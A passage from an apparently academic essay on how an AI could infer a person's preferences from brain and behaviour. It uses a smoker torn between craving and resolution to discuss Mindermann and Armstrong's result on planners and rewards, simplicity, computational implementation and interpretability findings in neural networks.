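Her resolution has the opposite problem. If she would have reached for the packet on Wednesday whether or not she had made the resolution, it made no difference to what she did. An AI that kept only the variables that made a difference to that choice would discard the resolution, which is the best evidence that she slipped. When people fail to act on something they care about, a search for the causes of what they did will tend to miss that they care about it.

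The AI could avoid this mistake by looking at more of Ana's behaviour. If she would not have bought the gum or felt annoyed on Thursday without her resolution, then the resolution affects what she does and feels, which is useful evidence that it exists and is more than talk. But the craving has effects too, and neither the number nor the size of these effects shows which of the two Ana would want the AI to act on.

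### What would settle it

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, suggests a way to measure how well a higher-level explanation works without lower-level details. A lower-level detail is conditionally irrelevant if changing it makes no further difference to the outcome once we have fixed the higher-level variable. Researchers could test this in an artificial network that has learned to pursue conflicting goals. They could change the activity of individual units while holding the strength of one goal constant, and count how often the network's choice changes. They could then repeat the test for groups of units of different sizes, much as Hoel proposes measuring effective information in larger and larger groups of neurons.

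The researchers would need to decide beforehand which situations to compare and how to weight them, and then try other reasonable weights. If the details below one level were irrelevant to nearly every choice under all of these weights, that level would be a good place to look for the causes of the network's behaviour. If the best level changed with the choice or the weights, the network's designers could not use causation alone to pick one. If the best level contained both a state like Ana's craving and a state like her resolution, the researchers could measure how strongly each affected behaviour, but somebody would still have to decide which one to treat as what the network values.

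## Can facts about the brain settle the level without a value judgement?

The AI's designers would not have to take sides between Ana's craving and her resolution if the complete facts about her brain and behaviour fitted only one reading of her. But Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour always fits many readings, even if the AI already knows what a person would do in every situation.

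### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong split a person's policy, π, into two parts. A reward function *R* scores every action in every situation. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. A pair of planner and reward function fits the person if *p(R)* = π.

Any reward function can fit any policy, because one can always choose a planner that outputs that policy whatever the reward is.

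Suppose Ana faces only two situations. On Sunday she has no packet of cigarettes and abstains, and on Wednesday she has one and smokes. The following five pairs fit this behaviour.

| Reading | Scores | How she chooses | What an AI serving these scores would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 1 for abstaining, 0 for smoking | takes the higher score, but the lower one if she sees a packet | keep her from smoking on both days |
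| Reversed slip | −1 for abstaining, 0 for smoking | takes the lower score, but the higher one if she sees a packet | get her to smoke on both days |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for the alternative | takes the higher score | leave her as she is |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for the alternative | takes the lower score | get her to smoke on Sunday and abstain on Wednesday |
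| Indifferent | 0 for everything | abstains on Sunday and smokes on Wednesday, whatever the scores | anything |

All five make the same predictions, and an AI could not protect Ana by hedging between them. Regret is the gap between what the AI achieves for her and the best it could have achieved. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem which implies that, whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest possible. They see this as a case of David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

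### Does simplicity help?

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. With one extra step that applies the planner to the reward, the program for any fitting pair can also output the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a line or two of code can turn the policy into the greedy, anti-greedy or indifferent pair, so these three are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Two minus signs turn the slip reading into its reverse, so simplicity barely distinguishes what Ana wants from the opposite.

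This seems to conflict with Oesterheld's formula, which favoured Ana's wish to quit over a wish to do exactly what she does. But Oesterheld assumes a roughly rational agent, which fixes the planner in advance. If the planner can vary, a simple goal may need a complicated planner to explain Ana's slips, so the combined description may be no shorter. Mindermann and Armstrong call this kind of assumption normative, because it concerns what someone values or what counts as her error, and observation alone does not supply it.

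They also argue, less formally, that a sensible pair is much more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias and its size. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about whether a choice was rational after hearing an argument.

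In an online exchange with Armstrong, a critic replied that the sensible pair might still be the simplest. The indifferent planner contains Ana's whole policy, and the shortest way to write that policy might be to describe what she wants and how she goes wrong. Suppose this description takes 1,000 bits and no shorter program produces her behaviour. The indifferent pair then takes the same 1,000 bits plus perhaps 20 to package them as a planner, so the sensible pair is simpler. But if a 900-bit program can produce her behaviour without describing her wants, the indifferent pair takes only 920 bits and is simpler than the sensible pair.

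The critic added that Mindermann and Armstrong's reasoning would also undermine physics, which explains events by laws and starting conditions. One could replace the laws with a list of everything that ever happens, yet most people trust simplicity to favour the real laws. Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict events, so their work would be finished if they had unlimited data and computing power, but someone who could predict everything Ana does would still have to separate her wants from her mistakes. The critic replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different, and they need the laws for that.

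Armstrong's strongest reply was that a sensible pair contains more information than a degenerate one. A sensible pair implies that being swayed by an irrelevant number is a bias, and that paying more for better chocolate is not. The degenerate pairs imply nothing so detailed. He compared the pairs to compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture and another unpacks into the same picture plus a large, unrelated one, the second file must be bigger. The critic objected that the facts about bias might follow from the behaviour in some simple way, so the second picture might not be unrelated. Armstrong conceded that this was possible, but thought it unlikely because nobody has found such a way.

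The critic seems right that this half of the argument is unproven. But even if the sensible pair is the simplest, it may be only a few bits simpler than its reverse. Which of the two needs the extra minus signs depends on whether the programming language starts from "take the highest" or "take the lowest". The critic also doubted that simplicity would be enough. The simplest account of a brain might have many parts instead of two, and people would have to debate which parts the AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

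### Looking inside

The theorem is about behaviour, but Ku's AI can also see the brain. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of access to an agent. Black-box access reveals what the agent does in any situation. White-box access also reveals its algorithm. Structured white-box access also reveals what each part of the algorithm is, as if the parts were labelled "beliefs", "preferences" or "action selector", for example. Ku's AI has white-box access to Ana and has to work out the labels.

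Simplicity helps when inferring an algorithm from behaviour. Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, since one can always add calculations that have no effect, but removing those calculations leaves a model that predicts behaviour well. An AI that can see the brain can also check which algorithm the brain uses.

The step from algorithm to labels is different, because the labels do not affect any prediction. Suppose that two modules in Ana's brain both take in what she sees and both feed a third. If the AI swaps the labels "beliefs" and "preferences", the diagram stays the same. The AI can also move the boundaries, and a preference for simplicity then favours bad labels. For example, it might shrink the first two modules to wires and call everything else the action selector. That labelling is almost the same as the indifferent planner, and it is simpler than a sensible one because it does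 not have to specify where the real boundaries are. If the AI instead expands "preferences" to fill nearly the whole brain, it gets the greedy or the anti-greedy planner.

Armstrong's remedy is to add assumptions about preferences, for example that they change more slowly than beliefs and that sudden changes in them tend to accompany personal crises. He hopes a few such assumptions would let an AI divide a brain into plausible modules, but admits that beliefs, preferences and biases may be too entangled for that.

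Some of these assumptions look like ordinary psychology, because an AI can measure how fast a module changes without any view about what Ana should want. But her smoking habit also changes slowly, so someone still has to decide whether a slow-changing state that guides her actions is a preference or a habit.

A commenter on Armstrong's post raised a deeper problem. Perhaps no part of the algorithm is the preferences. If the algorithm has parameters *a*, *b*, *c* and so on, then

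preferences = *f(a, b, c, ...)*,

where only the people interpreting the agent ever compute *f*. Suppose that Ana's resolution has a strength of 8 and her craving a strength of 6, but that on Wednesday she gives her resolution only half of her attention. Her action depends on 0.5 × 8 − 6 = −2, so she smokes. One onlooker concludes that she prefers smoking by 2 points. Another treats her divided attention as a limitation, calculates 8 − 6 = 2, and concludes that she prefers quitting. They agree about every number in her brain, and the second result need not appear anywhere in it.

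One reply in the discussion was that any model is in some onlooker's head, including a model of which algorithm the agent runs. That is true, but the two onlookers could settle a dispute about the algorithm by experiment, and it is hard to see how an experiment would settle their dispute about *f*.

### Rocks that compute

Philosophers also puzzle over what it takes for a physical thing to run an algorithm. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. In *What is a physical realization*, Giunti (2017) quotes Hilary Putnam's claim that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton".

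Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through physical states 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an automaton alternates between wanting a cigarette and wanting to quit. If we map states 1 and 3 to the first want and states 2 and 4 to the second, the rock has gone through the same sequence as the automaton. This seems to satisfy what *Computation in Context* (2024) calls the simple mapping account, which requires only that we can group physical states and map the groups to the model's states in a way that matches the model's transitions.

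Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails because implementation requires more than this. The map must respect counterfactuals, so the rock would also have to do what the automaton would do from other states and with other inputs. The map must also respect structure, so if the automaton's state has several components, each needs its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect each other as the components do. A rock meets neither requirement. Ku's condition on implementation maps already includes the counterfactual requirement, as long as the condition holds for every possible brain state and not just the ones that occur.

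Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended the weaker claim that over a limited period every open system goes through the steps an automaton takes as it runs a program. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that a list of whole numbers would "implement" any program in this way, because the map just lists the program's steps. Whatever Bishop's claim implies about consciousness, it matters little for reading values, because an AI needs to know what Ana would choose in other circumstances and can't learn that from a map of what actually happened.

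### Networks with nothing hidden

Chalmers's conditions rule out the rock, but they may not be enough for more complicated systems. Artificial networks are a good test because researchers can record and change every part of them.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm matches any network that gives the same outputs, if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. The match also holds under interventions. Replacing part of the network's internal state with its value for a different input changes the output as the algorithm implies. The theorem has several conditions, including that the network never loses information about its input and is large enough to fit the algorithm.

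Sutter and colleagues tested small language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". With elaborate maps, they could perfectly match an algorithm for this task to untrained networks with random settings, which could not do the task. With linear maps, which can do little more than rotate a network's internal states, they got close to a perfect match only after training. This suggests that linear maps are a better guide, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally.

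If these results carried over to brains, an AI with unrestricted maps could find two algorithms in Ana's brain that both pass every intervention test, one in which she wants to quit but slips, and one in which she wants to smoke on Wednesdays.

Even modest maps allow many interpretations of the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to report whether exactly one of two inputs was on. They found 85 sub-networks that could each do the whole task alone, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also started with two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect ways of locating one or the other in the network. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

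Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, although the decline was not significant beyond four tasks. This is mildly encouraging, because brains also do many things with the same neurons. But larger networks had more explanations, and brains are very large.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found something similar in real language models, using questions such as "What is the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower?" Copying the activity of 12 neurons from a simpler question about the country often made a model answer "France" instead of "Paris". Two separate subsets of the 12 were each enough to change which answer the model preferred on 13 of the 15 questions where it was less confident, but on only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so this pattern is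 only a hint. If brains are similar, the AI would find the most competing explanations where Ana is most torn.

More specific claims are easier to settle. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 networks to perfect accuracy on one task and found that the smallest group of units carrying the key variable had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They had to intervene on the networks to find this, because behaviour could not reveal it. In language models, they established 220 of 223 claims about such groups with a controlled risk of error. But they first had to define what it means to carry a variable. Once someone had defined "carry" and "resolution", an AI could establish which neurons carry Ana's resolution, but that would not settle whether the resolution outranks the craving.

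Unlike these networks, brains are noisy and full of loops. Sutter and colleagues leave both complications to future work, so their theorem does not apply directly to brains. Even so, complete access to a brain and counterfactual tests do not guarantee a unique explanation. The AI also needs some limit on which maps to allow.

### Limits that come from facts

We can rule out some maps without deciding what anyone should want. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that a good explanation should predict what a system does in new cases. They imagine a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, such as two matching shapes and two matching faces. If she really compares the relations, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down. A contrived map would give no reason to expect that. Sutter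 and colleagues found that a map fitted using some people's names no longer matched when they tested it on other names.

The way brains are organised could also limit the choice of level. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) assumes that many low-level parts do similar jobs, as many neurons do. It proves that an existing method can then recover a valid higher-level causal model without researchers specifying in advance what to look for. Researchers could check whether a given brain region fits the assumption. If it does, they might be able to use the method to choose a level on factual grounds, though the method would not label any of the variables it found as a value.

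Geiger and colleagues also discuss a problem much like Ana's slips. Suppose a network follows a simple algorithm except on one input, which it gets wrong. A second algorithm with that exception built in fits the network perfectly. To say that the network made an error, we have to prefer the first algorithm, although it fits less well. They suggest this preference might be justified if the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it.

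This is the most promising factual account of a slip. Ana is annoyed on Thursday, buys gum, and asks her friend to keep the packet out of sight. All of this pushes her behaviour back towards her resolution, and an AI could measure it. But her craving pushes her back towards smoking. If she goes without cigarettes for long enough, she may become restless and find an excuse to visit the friend who smokes. An AI that only looked for corrections would find them in both directions. To give more weight to regret than to restlessness, it would need a reason to think that regret better represents what Ana values.

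### Is "preference" a natural concept?

A more optimistic view is that preferences are a natural abstraction, meaning a concept that any good predictor would discover. A commenter on *Learning human preferences* argued that if people find a concept useful, an AI probably will too. Attributing preferences to people helps us predict how they will change their plans when they learn something new, and it should help an AI do the same.

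Another comment gave the example of a hockey match in which the teams switch ends at the start of the second period. Someone who describes each team's goal separately from its tactics can predict the rest of the match by changing one fact, while someone who mixes the two has to rewrite the whole description. Modularity can therefore make a description simpler, so an AI looking for a short account of people might separate what they want from how they get it without being told to.

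The reply in the discussion was that this separation feels easy to people because they are born with a theory of mind or learn one early. It might not be simple for an agent without one. This seems to be an empirical question, as was also noted in the reply.

Ku's AI, like Dennett's Martians, could also predict Ana's behavior without using the concept. Even a predictor that used the concept might treat her craving as a preference like any other. The hockey example doesn't raise this second problem, because players don't usually wish they were trying to score at the other end.

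### Which grounds need a value judgement?

The table sorts the main grounds for choosing a level. All of them can use facts about Ana, but they need a normative assumption at different points.

| Ground | What facts can settle | Where a normative assumption enters |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive gain | which description predicts her best for a given amount of effort | in treating the best predictor's "wants" as her values |
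| Compression | which description is shortest in a given language | in treating the shortest account of her wants as correct |
| Causal fit | which variables make a difference to her actions | in deciding which of these causes are values |
| Endorsement | which description she would accept if asked in a given way | in giving her acceptance authority, and choosing when and how to ask |
| Moral relevance | which states involve suffering, planning and so on, once someone has defined these | in the choice of what matters morally |

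The first three grounds can select a level without a normative assumption, but they require modelling choices, such as the weights in Ku's scoring rule or in effective information. These choices can determine whether Ana's resolution appears in the description, even though they are not judgements about what is good for her.

Endorsement requires the assumption that Ana has a special say in what she values, which many people would accept. Mindermann and Armstrong warn against simply adopting people's own assessments, because these change with details such as the order of questions, and people are partly blind to their own biases. Moral relevance is normative from the start. For instance, someone who chooses the level at which suffering appears has already decided that suffering matters.

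Defining the word "preference" postpones the value judgement but doesn't remove it. One could reasonably define a preference as a state that guides planning, survives reflection and prompts regret when one acts against it. Whether Ana prefers to quit would then be a matter of fact, but the AI's designers would still have to decide that it should act on preferences in this sense and not on cravings.

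### What would show that no assumption is needed

Experiments could at least show whether facts are enough to separate wants from mistakes. Researchers could train many different AI systems to predict people's behaviour and brain activity, without telling them what counts as a want or a mistake. They could then look in each system for variables that play these roles, accepting a match only if it also holds for new people and situations.

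Most importantly, the systems would have to agree with each other about conflicted desires, and keep agreeing when the researchers changed the systems' design, the measure of simplicity and the amount of computing power. Their shared answers would also have to match what people later said about their own slips, without any of the systems having learned from such statements. An AI could then identify what people want, including which of their acts are slips, without a normative assumption. The designers would need a normative assumption only to decide that the AI should help people get what they want. If the systems agreed that Ana had forgotten her gum but disagreed about her craving, the facts would settle only the first case.

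The systems could not learn from ordinary human writing, because novels, advice columns and court judgements are full of opinions about who really wanted what and who merely gave in. A system trained on them could absorb people's shared normative assumptions. It might well conclude that Ana slipped, and most readers would agree, but that would not be evidence that the facts about her brain are enough.
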